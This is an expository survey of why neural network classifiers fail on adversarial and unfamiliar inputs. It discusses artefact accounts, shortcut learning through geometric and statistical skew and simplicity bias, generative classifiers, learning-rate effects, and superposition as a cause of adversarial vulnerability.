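Early neural networks for generating pictures often left a faint checkerboard in them, an artefact of how the networks enlarged a small grid of numbers into a picture. Such a network spreads each number over a patch of the larger picture. If the patches are three pixels wide and a new one starts every two pixels, neighbouring patches overlap on every second pixel, so pixels along one dimension alternate between one contribution and two. In two dimensions, pixels receive one, two or four contributions, and this unevenness can show up as a grid.

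Buckner attributes the checkerboard pattern to an interaction between the stride, which is the spacing between patches, and the statistics of the input, and notes that the pattern can contain information about where the edges of objects usually are. Augustus Odena and colleagues reduced the checkerboards with a method that resizes the image first. Buckner thinks research on artefacts should follow this example, because once researchers knew the cause, they could predict when the pattern would appear and take steps against it.

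The checkerboards appear in the output of generators, but the argument concerns features inside classifiers, where something similar could happen. If a classifier scans an image through three-pixel windows that move two pixels at a time, every second pixel falls inside two windows and the rest inside one. Unless the weights compensate, the network will be more sensitive to some pixels because of their position, and attacks will tend to exploit those pixels. This might explain where in an image a network is easy to disturb, but not why training on the disturbances teaches another network to recognise deer.

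### Ensembles and containments

Buckner's first proposal is to classify the features that networks detect and find out which architectures and settings produce each type. Goh's reply to Ilyas and colleagues had already made a start, using features that are simple weighted sums of pixel values. For these, Goh showed that

usefulness under attack = ordinary usefulness − limit on the attack × (size of the weights ÷ spread of the feature's values)

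A feature is therefore fragile if its weights are large compared with how much it varies across real images. Goh examined the main directions of variation in pictures of trucks and frogs. The directions that captured fine detail were less useful and less robust, and none was clearly both useful and fragile. But Goh could combine directions to build features that were useful and fragile, and described two ways to do it.

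An ensemble adds up many cues, each almost useless on its own. Suppose an image has 100 faint cues with independent random noise. Each typically varies by 0.01 on the brightness scale but leans towards the correct label by only 0.001. If the noise follows a normal curve, one cue alone gives the right label 54% of the time, while the sum of all 100 gives it 84%. An attack that moves every cue 0.002 away from the correct label reverses the lean, and accuracy falls to 16%.

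A containment is a feature that mixes a good cue with a bad one. Suppose an obvious cue always equals the label, +1 or −1, and a second cue is random but varies just as much. The feature 0.8 × obvious + 0.6 × random is useful, since its average agreement with the label is 0.8. If an attack can change the obvious cue by only 0.1 but the random one by 3, the average agreement under attack falls to 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.08. The obvious cue alone would be both more useful and more robust.

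Buckner suggests that science might keep ensembles but could regard containments as unwanted artefacts, because they are arbitrary mixtures like "grue" and a better feature can always replace them. (Buckner describes ensembles as robust, but Goh constructed them as examples of non-robust features.)

This classification supports the argument less than it might seem to. Containments cannot explain the shifted-label experiment, as Goh and the original team agreed. An attack on a containment would change only its random part and leave the original animal's obvious cue in place. A new network trained on attacked cat images labelled "deer" would then connect the cat's obvious cue with "deer" and fail on ordinary images, but the actual networks did much better than guessing. The experiment therefore rules out the kind of feature that Buckner calls an artefact. Ensembles remain possible, but an ensemble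 is a sum of weak cues present in the images, so it doesn't have to be an artefact.

### What makes a pattern an artefact?

Engineers often define artefacts as patterns that processing introduces and nobody wants, but what people want varies. Buckner mentions the 721 lens flares that one fan counted in the 2009 *Star Trek* film. The director, J. J. Abrams, intended the flares, so by this definition they may not be artefacts.

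Carl Craver and Talia Dan-Cohen, a philosopher and an anthropologist at Washington University in St. Louis (WashU), define an artefact partly by the researcher's purpose. According to WashU's *One researcher’s artifact is another’s result*, the causal part of their account requires that something disrupts the normal chain of causes between the thing under study and the data. The pragmatic part holds that the right chain depends on what the researcher wants to learn. Kidney stones, for example, produce sparkles on an ultrasound image. These are artefacts for someone studying the kidney's anatomy, since nothing in it sparkles, but a result for a doctor looking for stones.

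Feest (2022), in *Data quality, experimental artifacts, and the reactivity of the psychological subject matter*, defines an experimental artefact as a conclusion that researchers draw from data while relying on a false assumption about how the data arose. For example, biochemists believed for some years that they had discovered a new structure in bacteria, the mesosome, but their technique for preparing the samples had created what they saw under the electron microscope. Feest would say that the data did not support the conclusion that mesosomes are real.

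Similarly, if a network labels an altered picture of a panda "gibbon", the label is bad evidence about the animal, but it may still be good evidence that the picture contains a pattern that other networks would also call "gibbon".

Separating the cause of a pattern from its use removes much of the difficulty. Whether a pattern is good evidence depends on what someone is using it for, but whether it came from an interaction between the data and the processing does not. The argument needs only the causal sense of "artefact", with the warning that such patterns are often bad evidence for people who don't know their cause.

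### Can a pattern be both real and an artefact?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that experimental scientists sometimes use "artifact" for results that are not manifestations of natural phenomena. Buckner describes a case that makes this distinction between artifacts and natural phenomena less clear. Many birds have four kinds of colour-detecting cell in their eyes, while most people have three, so a patch of plumage that looks dull to us may look striking to another bird. The visible contrast depends on the bird's eye, but we would still say that the plumage really has the pattern.

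We can separate the cases by asking what a different instrument would record. A device that measured the light from the feathers at each wavelength would record the difference that the bird sees, but no accurate instrument would record a value of 1.18 in the square wave. The overshoot still marks a real jump in the wave, so an artefact can reliably indicate something real without resembling it.

Buckner's preprint proposed another test, which the published version dropped. If manipulating a pattern could change something in the world, that would be strong evidence that the pattern isn't just an artefact. Medication might remove the migraine aura, but it would not change the forest. But if changing a pattern in a protein chain changed how the protein folded, the pattern would be more than a product of the analysis.

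This test works better for proteins than for photographs. Redrawing a panda's outline in a picture doesn't change the animal any more than altering the fine static does, yet nobody thinks the outline is an artefact. To apply the test to images, researchers would have to change the photographed object, such as an animal's fur, and see whether the pattern in the picture changes too. Buckner also concedes that the test may be too strict for some sciences.

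### Does transfer rule out artefacts?

The same adversarial example often fools several networks, and Ilyas and colleagues took this as a sign that the networks had learned the same patterns from the data. This transfer is evidence against the idea that each network merely memorised its own random noise, but it is much weaker evidence against artefacts, because artefacts are reproducible. Two cameras with the same lens produce similar flares, and any two computers that add up the same 25 sine waves produce the same overshoot. Networks with similar designs and training may likewise produce similar artefacts.

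Buckner's second proposal, triangulation, is meant to deal with this. Sociologists often have no fully trustworthy method, so they study the same question with several very different ones and place more trust in a result that all of them produce. Machine learning researchers could likewise train networks on the same data with many methods and settings. A feature that appeared under all of them would be less likely to be an artefact. But Buckner says this is difficult because researchers who don't know what produces a feature also don't know which settings to vary.

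In the square wave example, varying the number of waves would not expose the overshoot as an artefact. With 25, 125 or a million waves, we would find a peak of about 1.179 every time, and we might conclude that the signal really rises that high. We would have to change how we combine the waves. For example, instead of using only the last sum, we could average all the sums so far, including the flat line at 0 that we have before adding any waves. The result never leaves the range from −1 to +1, so the overshoot disappears.

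Li and colleagues in effect tried triangulation by comparing training methods, and they found poor transfer between them, which suggests that the training method helps determine which patterns appear. Crawford and colleagues' score cannot be used to distinguish a shared artefact from a pattern in the data, because all the networks it compares were trained with the same method.

Triangulation would not be conclusive either way. A pattern that disappears under another method may still be real, since human eyes miss patterns in plumage that birds can see. A pattern that appears under every method may come from something all the methods share, such as the cameras that took the photographs. Nakkiran's specially built examples are easier to interpret because they hardly transfer to other networks, so they look like faults in one network rather than artefacts of a common method.

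### Can people see the patterns?

Human vision works very differently from a neural network, so it could provide another check on whether the patterns are processing artefacts. If people responded to the same patterns, it would be harder to attribute them to a network's processing.

Buckner cites two studies that found some agreement between people and networks. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues made small alterations that could fool people who saw the images only briefly, in one example making a cat look like a dog. Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone (2019) showed people adversarial images made by several methods, many of which looked like nonsense, and asked which label from a list a computer would choose. For most of the images, people picked the network's label at rates well above chance. Zhou and Firestone suggest that networks capture what things look like but have never learned to distinguish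 this from what things are, whereas a person can say that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking that it is one.

Buckner (2021) goes further and argues that the labels networks give to adversarial examples may sometimes be correct. A network has to choose from a fixed set of labels, which doesn't include "nonsense that looks a bit like a dog", so it may be unfair to count its choice as an error.

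Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, replies that these studies cover only a selected subset of possible adversarial images, on which networks and people still roughly agree. Boge cites work by Marin Dujmović and colleagues in support, and gives other cases where networks and people disagree. For example, simulated snow can make networks misclassify images, but heavier snow is not generally more likely to do so, even though it makes the object harder for people to see.

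People can also score above chance while disagreeing with the network on most images. With ten labels to choose from, for example, someone who picked the network's label 30% of the time would be far above the 10% expected from guessing. Guessing how a computer would label an image is also a different task from seeing a pattern unprompted. The results are therefore decent evidence that people can detect something in certain adversarial images, especially those with large visible patterns, but they don't extend to the panda, whose alteration is too faint to notice.

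### Proxies that fail outside their range

Later philosophers have taken up Buckner's suggestion that networks detect predictive features for which people have no concept. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. Boge is more cautious and speaks of "functional concept proxies", which play the same causal role in a network as concepts play in human reasoning, but only in certain tasks. They fail at other tasks because they lack a real concept's connections to other concepts.

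A proxy can track a real pattern in the data and still fail when the task changes, so an error on a new kind of input is not enough to show that the network was relying on an artefact.

Boge describes a particle physics experiment that tests what a network's success depends on. Chang and colleagues used simulated collisions containing a hypothetical particle. They removed information about the particle's mass by weighting the collisions so that all masses were equally common. In one version of the simulation, the network then did no better than guessing. In another, its performance fell to that level only after they also removed information about the angles at which electrons and positrons scattered. The network had evidently relied on information in the data that physicists could name.

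An experiment like this can show that a feature is not just a product of the network, but researchers must name the feature before they can remove it, and they usually can't name inscrutable features. The test also does not rule out artefacts that were already in the data. Boge points out that simulations can introduce spurious patterns, which a network might then learn.

### From adversarial examples to unfamiliar inputs

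Buckner's paper is about adversarial examples, but the University of Houston's press release described it more broadly, as an explanation of failures on inputs outside the training data. Many such failures can be explained without artefacts. For example, when a network mistakes a cow on sand for a camel, it is relying on sand that anyone can see in the photograph.

To extend the argument, researchers would have to find a pattern in a network's activity that helps it classify inputs from the training distribution but causes errors on unaltered, unfamiliar ones. They would also have to rule out an ordinary shortcut in the images, and show that changing the processing, but not the images, changes the errors predictably. Research on checkerboard patterns met this last requirement for generated pictures.

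Freiesleben points out that training defines a best answer only for inputs that have some probability under the training distribution. For an input with zero probability, any answer fits the training goal equally well, so the network's output must depend partly on its architecture and training procedure. This lends the extension some plausibility. But the same dependence holds for every answer to such an input, right or wrong, and an artefact has to be a systematic, recurring pattern.

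Among the unaltered photographs that Zhang and colleagues studied, the groups of failing images differed widely between architectures. This could reflect either artefacts specific to each architecture or accidental faults in each trained network. Training several networks of the same architecture from different random starts would help distinguish the two, since an artefact of the architecture should appear in all of them.

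## How do the data and the training method together decide which features a network uses?

Buckner's artefacts would arise when a trained network processes an image. The data and the training method also interact earlier, during training, when they jointly determine how much weight the network gives each feature. This interaction doesn't require artefacts, since the shortcut may be a background that anyone can see. An explanation has to show why a network uses the background even when the bird itself would have been a perfect guide to the label.

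### Shortcuts in easy tasks

A network may use a shortcut because the reliable cue is imperfect and the shortcut adds information, or because the shortcut is simpler to learn. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) designed tasks that exclude both reasons. In these tasks, a stable cue predicts the label perfectly, and a straight boundary based on that cue separates the classes. The shortcut takes only two values and sometimes disagrees with the label. The input presents the two cues separately, and only the shortcut changes between training and use.

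Their theory covers linear classifiers, which add up weighted cues. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. If a linear classifier can fit all the training examples, gradient descent slowly approaches the max-margin classifier. This is the classifier with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that give every training example a score of at least 1 in favour of its correct label.

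In the simplest case, the stable cue and the shortcut are each +1 or −1, with weights w₁ and w₂. The score for the correct label is w₁ + w₂ if the shortcut agrees with the label and w₁ − w₂ if it disagrees. The max-margin classifier uses the smallest weights that make both scores at least 1, which are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so it ignores the shortcut even if the shortcut agrees with the label in 99% of examples. Real classifiers do use the shortcut, and Nagarajan and colleagues found two reasons.

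### Geometric skew

Some examples of a class are harder than others, and a large group is more likely to contain a very hard one. Suppose the stable cue always points to the correct label but varies in strength. Its lowest strength is 0.25 among the many examples where the shortcut agrees, and 1 among the few where it disagrees. A classifier that ignores the shortcut needs a weight of 4 on the stable cue to give the hardest example a score of 1. Weights of 1.6 on the stable cue and 0.6 on the shortcut also work:

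hardest example where the shortcut agrees: 1.6 × 0.25 + 0.6 = 1

hardest example where it disagrees: 1.6 × 1 − 0.6 = 1

Weights of 1.6 on the stable cue and 0.6 on the shortcut have a norm of about 1.7 instead of 4, so the max-margin classifier uses the shortcut. It fits every training example, but it misclassifies a new example with a stable cue of 0.25 and a shortcut that disagrees, because the score is 1.6 × 0.25 − 0.6 = −0.2.

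Nagarajan and colleagues call this geometric skew. Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit only the disagreeing examples with the stable cue, divided by the size needed to fit all the examples with it. In simplified form, their theorem states that the shortcut's weight lies between

1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1

As the disagreeing examples become rarer, r shrinks towards 0 and the shortcut's weight must rise to about 1 or more. Reversing the shortcut then lowers a score by about 2, so an example that scored 1 is misclassified. If the two groups are equally hard to fit, r is 1 and the weight must be zero.

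The theorem matters in practice only if larger datasets need larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues confirmed this for CIFAR-10 and for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They did not prove why, but they suspect the reason is that larger datasets include rarer and harder examples.

They also tested the idea on health records, using a linear classifier to separate lower from higher levels of obesity. Trained on the original records, the classifier labeled every test record correctly and gave almost no weight to whether a person used public transport. The researchers then selected training records so that public transport use agreed with the label for 581 people and disagreed for 10. A classifier trained on these records was right for 99.5% of test records where public transport use agreed with the label, but only 57.2% where it disagreed.

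The image experiments show that the shortcut can be hard to spot. In one, a ResNet had to tell cats from dogs in 18,000 pictures, nearly all bluish, with about 20 greenish ones. Colour was unrelated to the label, yet accuracy fell by 20 percentage points or more when all the test pictures were greenish. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that subtracting the green channel from the blue leaves a copy of the animal in a bluish picture but a negative of it in a greenish one. A network can therefore use this difference to recognise animals in almost all the training pictures, but it will be misled by the greenish ones. Checking whether colour predicted the label would not have revealed this shortcut. Accuracy fell less when 10% of the training pictures were greenish.

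### Statistical skew

Even without geometric skew, gradient descent can take extremely long to approach the max-margin classifier. Take the simplest case again, with both cues equal to +1 or −1, and let the shortcut agree with the label in a share p of examples. If the loss on an example is e^(−score) and training starts from zero weights and takes very small steps, the weights after time t are given exactly by

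w₁ + w₂ = ln(1 + 2pt)

w₁ − w₂ = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

The table shows the shortcut's weight divided by the stable cue's weight, calculated from these formulas. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

| Training time | Shortcut agrees in 60% | Shortcut agrees in 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

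At the start of training, every example has the same loss and affects the weights equally. If the shortcut matches the label in 95% of examples, the average push on its weight is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, almost as strong as the push of 1 on the stable cue's weight. The examples where the shortcut is wrong then keep a higher loss, which eventually stops the shortcut's weight from growing beyond about 1.5. Gradient descent never removes this weight, and its ratio to the stable cue's weight falls only because the stable cue's weight keeps growing. That growth slows as the losses shrink.

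A ratio of 0.37 causes no errors as long as both cues have a strength of 1. But if the shortcut became three times as strong once the network was in use, it would outweigh the stable cue whenever the two disagreed.

To isolate statistical skew in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each of 30,000 digit images, one with a shortcut that agreed with the label and one with a shortcut that disagreed. This control set had neither statistical nor geometric skew. They then duplicated the agreeing images until these outnumbered the disagreeing ones ten to one. This added only statistical skew, because duplicates don't make a dataset harder to fit. Networks trained on the duplicated set were more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut, and the researchers found the same with CIFAR-10.

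Showing the disagreeing examples more often removes statistical skew but not geometric skew, because repeating the same few examples leaves the geometry unchanged. For geometric skew, Nagarajan and colleagues suggest requiring a larger margin on the disagreeing examples, which works only if someone can identify them.

### Simplicity bias

The stable cue in these tasks was as easy to use as the shortcut. In photographs the stable cue is often harder to use, since recognising a bird takes more processing than recognising blue water. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's complexity by the fewest straight pieces in a boundary that classifies as well as possible with that feature. The simplest boundary is a single cut-off. If the two classes alternate in five bands along a scale, the boundary needs four pieces.

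The researchers trained networks on data with one simple feature and 49 complex, five-band features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. The networks used only the simple feature. Scrambling the other 49 left their performance unchanged, while scrambling the simple one reduced it to the level of guessing. When the researchers removed the simple feature before training, the same kinds of network learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy.

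Another experiment is harder to explain by the statistics of the data. Shah and colleagues made the simple feature noisy, so that it could give at most 95% accuracy, and paired it with complex seven-band features that each allowed 100%. Networks with one or two hidden layers scored 94% to 95% on new data from the same source and still ignored every complex feature. They fitted at least 98% of the training examples, so they had apparently memorised many of the exceptions instead of learning a feature that would classify them correctly. Neither combining several networks nor adversarial training removed the bias towards the simple feature.

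These results come from unusually clean data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers have demonstrated extreme simplicity bias on partly artificial datasets because they lacked a general definition of a feature. Refitting the last layer showed that networks trained on Waterbirds don't ignore the bird completely.

### How predictive a feature is and how easy it is to extract

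*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties that other work had often mixed together. A feature's predictivity is how often it indicates the correct label, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. With artificial data, the researchers could raise a feature's availability by multiplying its signal, without making it more predictive.

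Hermann and colleagues compared each network with the statistically best classifier for the same data. This matters because using a shortcut is sometimes right. If the main feature is correct only 90% of the time, the best classifier may also give some weight to a second feature. They therefore define shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the best classifier's reliance on it.

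When two features were each 90% predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut feature was amplified enough, they relied on it more than on the main feature, even though it was less predictive. Deeper networks were more biased toward the more available feature. Networks with purely linear units showed little of this bias, but adding a single layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, produced it.

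The theory in the paper predicts that a ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger a × μ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance of its average from the boundary between the classes, in standard deviations. A 90% predictive feature has μ = 1.28 and an 85% predictive one has μ = 1.04, so the less predictive feature should dominate once it is amplified about 1.24 times as much as the other. The derivation assumes a very wide network with one hidden layer and uses several approximations. The difference in sensitivity first appears in a ninth-order term, so the rule is a better guide to which feature the network favors than to how strongly it favors it.

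In images, larger objects are more available. Hermann and colleagues made images with a coloured circle and a coloured square, and a ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape even when its colour was less predictive than the smaller shape's. On Waterbirds images, they kept the bird 99% predictive and varied how often the background agreed with it. As agreement rose, accuracy on birds against the wrong background fell much more than it would have for the statistically best classifier. Removing patches or colour from the background raised accuracy on these birds again.

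The two properties are harder to separate in a trained network. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) used a different measure of availability and found that it was higher for shortcuts that agreed with the label more often. Frequent agreement may therefore make a network rely more on a shortcut partly by making the shortcut easier to extract.

### The same data with another training objective

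If the method matters, changing it should change the errors even when the training data stay the same. An ordinary classifier learns P(y | x), the probability of each label given the image. A generative classifier learns P(x | y), how probable an image is given each label. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built one from a noise-removing diffusion model. To classify an image, they do the following:

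1. Add random noise to the image.
2. Ask the model to predict the noise once for each possible label.
3. Repeat this with many samples of noise (100 in most of the experiments).
4. Choose the label with the lowest average error.

The reasoning resembles the explanation of statistical skew. Once an ordinary classifier has learned a shortcut that fits most training images, its loss on those images is close to zero, so they have little further effect on its weights. A generative classifier has to model the whole image, so the same images keep affecting its weights.

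In the table, each pair gives accuracy on ordinary test data, then on the worst group or the shifted data.

| Benchmark | Ordinary classifier | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8%, 32.2% | 96.8%, 79.4% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | 92.4%, 50.5% | 91.2%, 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue from a new hospital) | 95.2%, 78.3% | 98.3%, 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1%, 27.5% | 62.8%, 35.8% |
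| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6%, 53.3% | 79.8%, 61.4% |

All the classifiers started from random weights, which probably explains why the ordinary classifier did so much worse on Waterbirds than in earlier studies. The models in the image comparisons also differ in more than the training objective. The diffusion model had 395 million weights and the smallest ResNet had 26 million, although larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds. The diffusion model also received images compressed by a network trained on other pictures. With a simple compression method fitted only to the benchmark, the diffusion model's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, but its accuracy on the new hospital's tissue rose from 90.8% to 93.8%.

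The text experiment is better controlled, because Li, Kumar and Pathak trained the same language model on the same comments and changed only the position of the label. With the label after the comment, the model learned to predict the label and got 35.7% right in the group where it did worst. With the label before the comment, it learned to predict the text given the label and got 61.4% right in its worst group. Training the first version to predict the text as well did not help (35.4%), so the gain did not come simply from modelling language. But the generative version, with the label first, was 11.6 points less accurate on ordinary comments. For images, the repeated noise tests make the method too slow for most practical uses.

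### The same data with larger steps

The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the weights. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) varied it while keeping the data and architecture fixed. They used digits whose colour usually matched the label (Colored MNIST), pairs of digits in which only one determined the label (Double MNIST), and small photographs joined to digits (MNIST-CIFAR). In the test images, the shortcut feature, such as colour, no longer predicted the label. For CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, they report accuracy on the group the network classified worst.

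| Data | Network | Lowest to highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | fully connected | 72.7% to 76.1% |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet-18 | 68.3% to 91.5% |
| Double MNIST | ResNet-50 | 42.0% to 95.7% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | fully connected | 35.2% to 35.4% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | ResNet-18 | 26.2% to 47.5% |
| CelebA | Swin Transformer | 40.9% to 48.2% |

Higher rates generally gave higher accuracy, until training became unstable. The digit networks trained until they classified every training image correctly, so these differences could not have shown up in their training accuracy. The effect's size also depended on the architecture, and was tiny for fully connected networks on MNIST-CIFAR.

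Barsbey and colleagues propose that large steps quickly make a network's outputs more extreme, so that it makes confident mistakes on images where the shortcut disagrees with the label. Suppose a two-class network follows a shortcut that disagrees with the label in 2.5% of images, and it scores its chosen class 1 point higher than the other. The usual loss for an image is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the correct class's score minus the other's, so the disagreeing images account for about 10% of the total loss. If the gap between the scores grows to 5, they account for about 95%. Training then concentrates on these images, much as if the data contained more of them. Across training runs, accuracy rose closely with the peak share of the loss from such images. This correlation supports the proposal but doesn't prove it.

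### Varying the data and the method together

Other experiments keep the training method fixed and change the data. Hermann and colleagues varied the backgrounds in Waterbirds, and Zech and colleagues varied the pneumonia rates in data from two hospitals. To test directly for an interaction, researchers need to vary both the method and the data to see whether the benefit of changing the method depends on the data.

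Hermann and colleagues did this by training linear and ReLU networks on artificial data with many combinations of availability and predictivity. Amplifying the shortcut produced a clear bias in the ReLU networks but little in the linear ones.

Li, Kumar and Pathak found an even clearer interaction between data and training method with two linear classifiers, one generative and one ordinary. Their artificial data had a stable cue centred on +1 or −1, a shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and about a thousand noise cues. When the stable cue varied little (standard deviation 0.15), the two classifiers were about equally accurate on ordinary data, but the generative one did much better on data where the shortcut disagreed with the label. When the standard deviation was 0.6, the generative classifier did worse on both kinds of data.

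A reversal like this is stronger evidence than a change in the size of a gap, because no rescaling can change which of two classifiers is better. A gap can widen just because one dataset leaves more errors to remove, and the change might shrink on another scale, such as the probit scale.

The clearest reversal comes from artificial data, and the five benchmarks differ in too many ways to show which property of the data matters. A stronger test would use real photographs, separately vary how often the shortcut agrees with the label and how visible it is, and train several kinds of network on each version from many random starts. It could show whether the best method changes predictably with the data, and whether that still holds for shortcuts that nobody added deliberately.

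### Is "interaction" trivially true?

All learning depends on both data and a training method, so the claim that errors come from their interaction is informative only where it predicts something that the other explanations don't.

The statistics of the data do not fully determine which features a network uses. The ResNet-18s trained with different methods had all fitted the Colored MNIST training images, but their performance on the same new images differed by up to 23 points. The size of a cue can also affect whether a network uses it, even when large and small cues predict the label equally well, and a network can ignore a perfect feature in favour of one that is right 95% of the time. Simplicity bias can cause harm even without a misleading correlation. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* reports that models can perform worse on one group in balanced data with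 no obvious shortcut, because that group's examples are more complex for the model.

The explanation from brittle features makes a different mistake by placing the fault in the learner. If that were right, a better learner should remain better when the data change, but the better of the two linear classifiers became the worse one. A faulty learner should also keep using the shortcut when trained on data with neither skew. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that linear classifiers trained by gradient descent do not do this in their easy tasks. The same was only partly true of neural networks, since a ResNet trained on the CIFAR-10 control set was still somewhat sensitive to the shortcut. The researchers suspect further causes specific to how neural networks learn.

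Some results can be explained without an interaction between the data and the training method. Li, Kumar and Pathak found that generative classifiers were better overall than ordinary ones on Waterbirds and FMoW, but fell on the same line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy. On CelebA and CivilComments they lay above the line, so changing the method produced effective robustness on those datasets.

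## How do learned features combine into a wrong answer?

Training determines which features a network computes and how much weight each one gets. Whether the network misclassifies a particular input then depends on which of those features the input activates. A feature can activate when the thing it normally tracks is absent, or the features that would support the right answer can fail to activate. Researchers who study adversarial examples have mostly looked for features that activate when they shouldn't, while those who study unfamiliar inputs have mostly found features that don't activate when they should.

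### Interference between overlapping features

In the formula from the first section, a layer's activity is a weighted sum of feature directions. If the layer consists of 20 numbers, at most 20 directions can be at right angles to each other. A network can store more than 20 features if their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlap causes little interference if only a few features are active at a time. For instance, a zebra and a trumpet rarely appear in the same photograph.

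The overlap between two directions of length 1 is their dot product, which is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are identical. Suppose the network measures a target feature t by how far the layer's activity extends along the direction φₜ. In the same notation, the result is

fₜ(x) + f₁(x)(φ₁ · φₜ) + f₂(x)(φ₂ · φₜ) + …

where the sum runs over all the other features. Everything after the first term is interference, the false activation of one feature by others whose directions overlap with it. A network can suppress small amounts of interference by learning a threshold and treating any lower value as zero.

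Suppose fifty features each overlap the target feature by 0.1, and the threshold is 0.3. One of them at full strength (1) adds only 0.1 to the target, so the threshold removes that contribution. But if an attack raises all fifty by 0.1 each, they add 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, which is above the threshold, and the target feature becomes active in a picture that doesn't contain its cue. Raising the target feature itself by 0.1 would have added only 0.1.

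Contributions like these tend to cancel unless someone chooses their directions. If each of the fifty were equally likely to add or subtract 0.01, the total would typically be about 0.07 above or below zero, and it would reach 0.3 less than once in 80,000 inputs. An attacker can choose the direction of every change so that none of them cancel. An unfamiliar photograph could have the same effect only if it happened to activate many features that push the target the same way. Interference is therefore a more obvious explanation for adversarial errors than for natural ones.

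### Tests of the superposition hypothesis

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and may be the main one. Superposition would explain why the alterations look like static, because an attack would change many features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target.

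Gorton and Lewis first tested the idea on very small networks whose features they could specify in advance. Each network received 100 numbers, one per feature, compressed them into 20 and tried to reconstruct the originals. To vary the amount of superposition, they changed how often the features were zero, since networks store more features when fewer are active at once. They trained 30 networks and attacked them with alterations a tenth as large as the average input. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to disturb. Vulnerability dipped, however, when the networks stored features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. This may be because one member of such a pair can only push the other below zero, and the network replaces negative values with zero.

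The researchers then reversed the experiment, making the networks more robust and then measuring superposition. Adversarial training reduced the number of features the networks stored per dimension. In one comparison, the average interference between features was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one.

The first experiment does not completely isolate the effect of superposition, because changing how often features are zero also changes the inputs under attack. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have weakened the trend rather than produced it. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so that amount cannot fully explain robustness even in these tiny networks. The researchers suspect that the pattern of overlaps matters too.

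In a real classifier, ResNet18, the researchers could test only whether robustness affects superposition, not the reverse, because they had no way to change superposition directly. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the network, and estimated superposition from the error of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates a layer's activity by adding up a few directions from a large learned dictionary. More superposition should increase this error, and the error was lower for the more robust networks.

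Adversarial training changes ResNet18 in the way the hypothesis predicts, but this doesn't establish that superposition causes the network's errors. Activity would also be easier to approximate if it varied along fewer directions, whether or not those directions overlapped.

Attacks also activated more entries in the dictionary. In the last stage of the network, an ordinary image activated about 126 entries, while an image altered by a strong, repeated attack activated about 351. A weaker, one-step attack raised the number only to 128. The jump to 351 fits the hypothesis, but a dictionary fitted to ordinary activity might need more entries to describe any unusual activity.

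### Which features does adversarial training remove?

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training makes networks discard non-robust features, which leaves them fewer features to store. Elimadi tested this on the same kind of small network, multiplying 30 of the 100 features by 6.0 and the other 70 by 0.2, and called the first group robust and the second non-robust. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly those 70 features at all four sparsity levels tested, while ordinary networks dropped none at the two highest levels.

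Much of this result follows from the strengths that Elimadi assigned to the features. Training minimises squared error, and the strong features are 30 times as large as the weak ones, so losing a strong feature adds 900 times as much squared error as losing a weak one. The attacks were also large compared with the weak features. They were a tenth of the average input's size (roughly 0.9 to 1.4), while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. A network could hardly preserve a weak feature when an attack on it can be several times larger than the feature.

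The result is not completely trivial, because weakness alone did not remove the features. Ordinary training sometimes kept all the weak ones. But "non-robust" here only means weak. Ilyas and colleagues also require a non-robust feature to help predict a label, and these networks have no labels to predict.

Another of Elimadi's experiments is harder to reconcile with the proposal. All 100 features had the same strength, so none was designed to be more robust than the others, but networks still dropped more features under adversarial training than under ordinary training. The dropped features tended to have more harmful overlaps with the rest. Adversarial training may therefore reduce superposition simply because overlaps are harmful under attack. Elimadi says the next step is to test the explanation on real networks.

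Both studies used deliberate attacks, so they don't tell us how often interference causes errors on naturally unfamiliar inputs.

### When familiar features are missing

Unaltered pictures of unfamiliar things often produce less activity in a network than pictures of familiar things. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and then showed it all ten. Pictures from the six known classes activated about ten features above a chosen strength, compared with about six for pictures from the four new classes.

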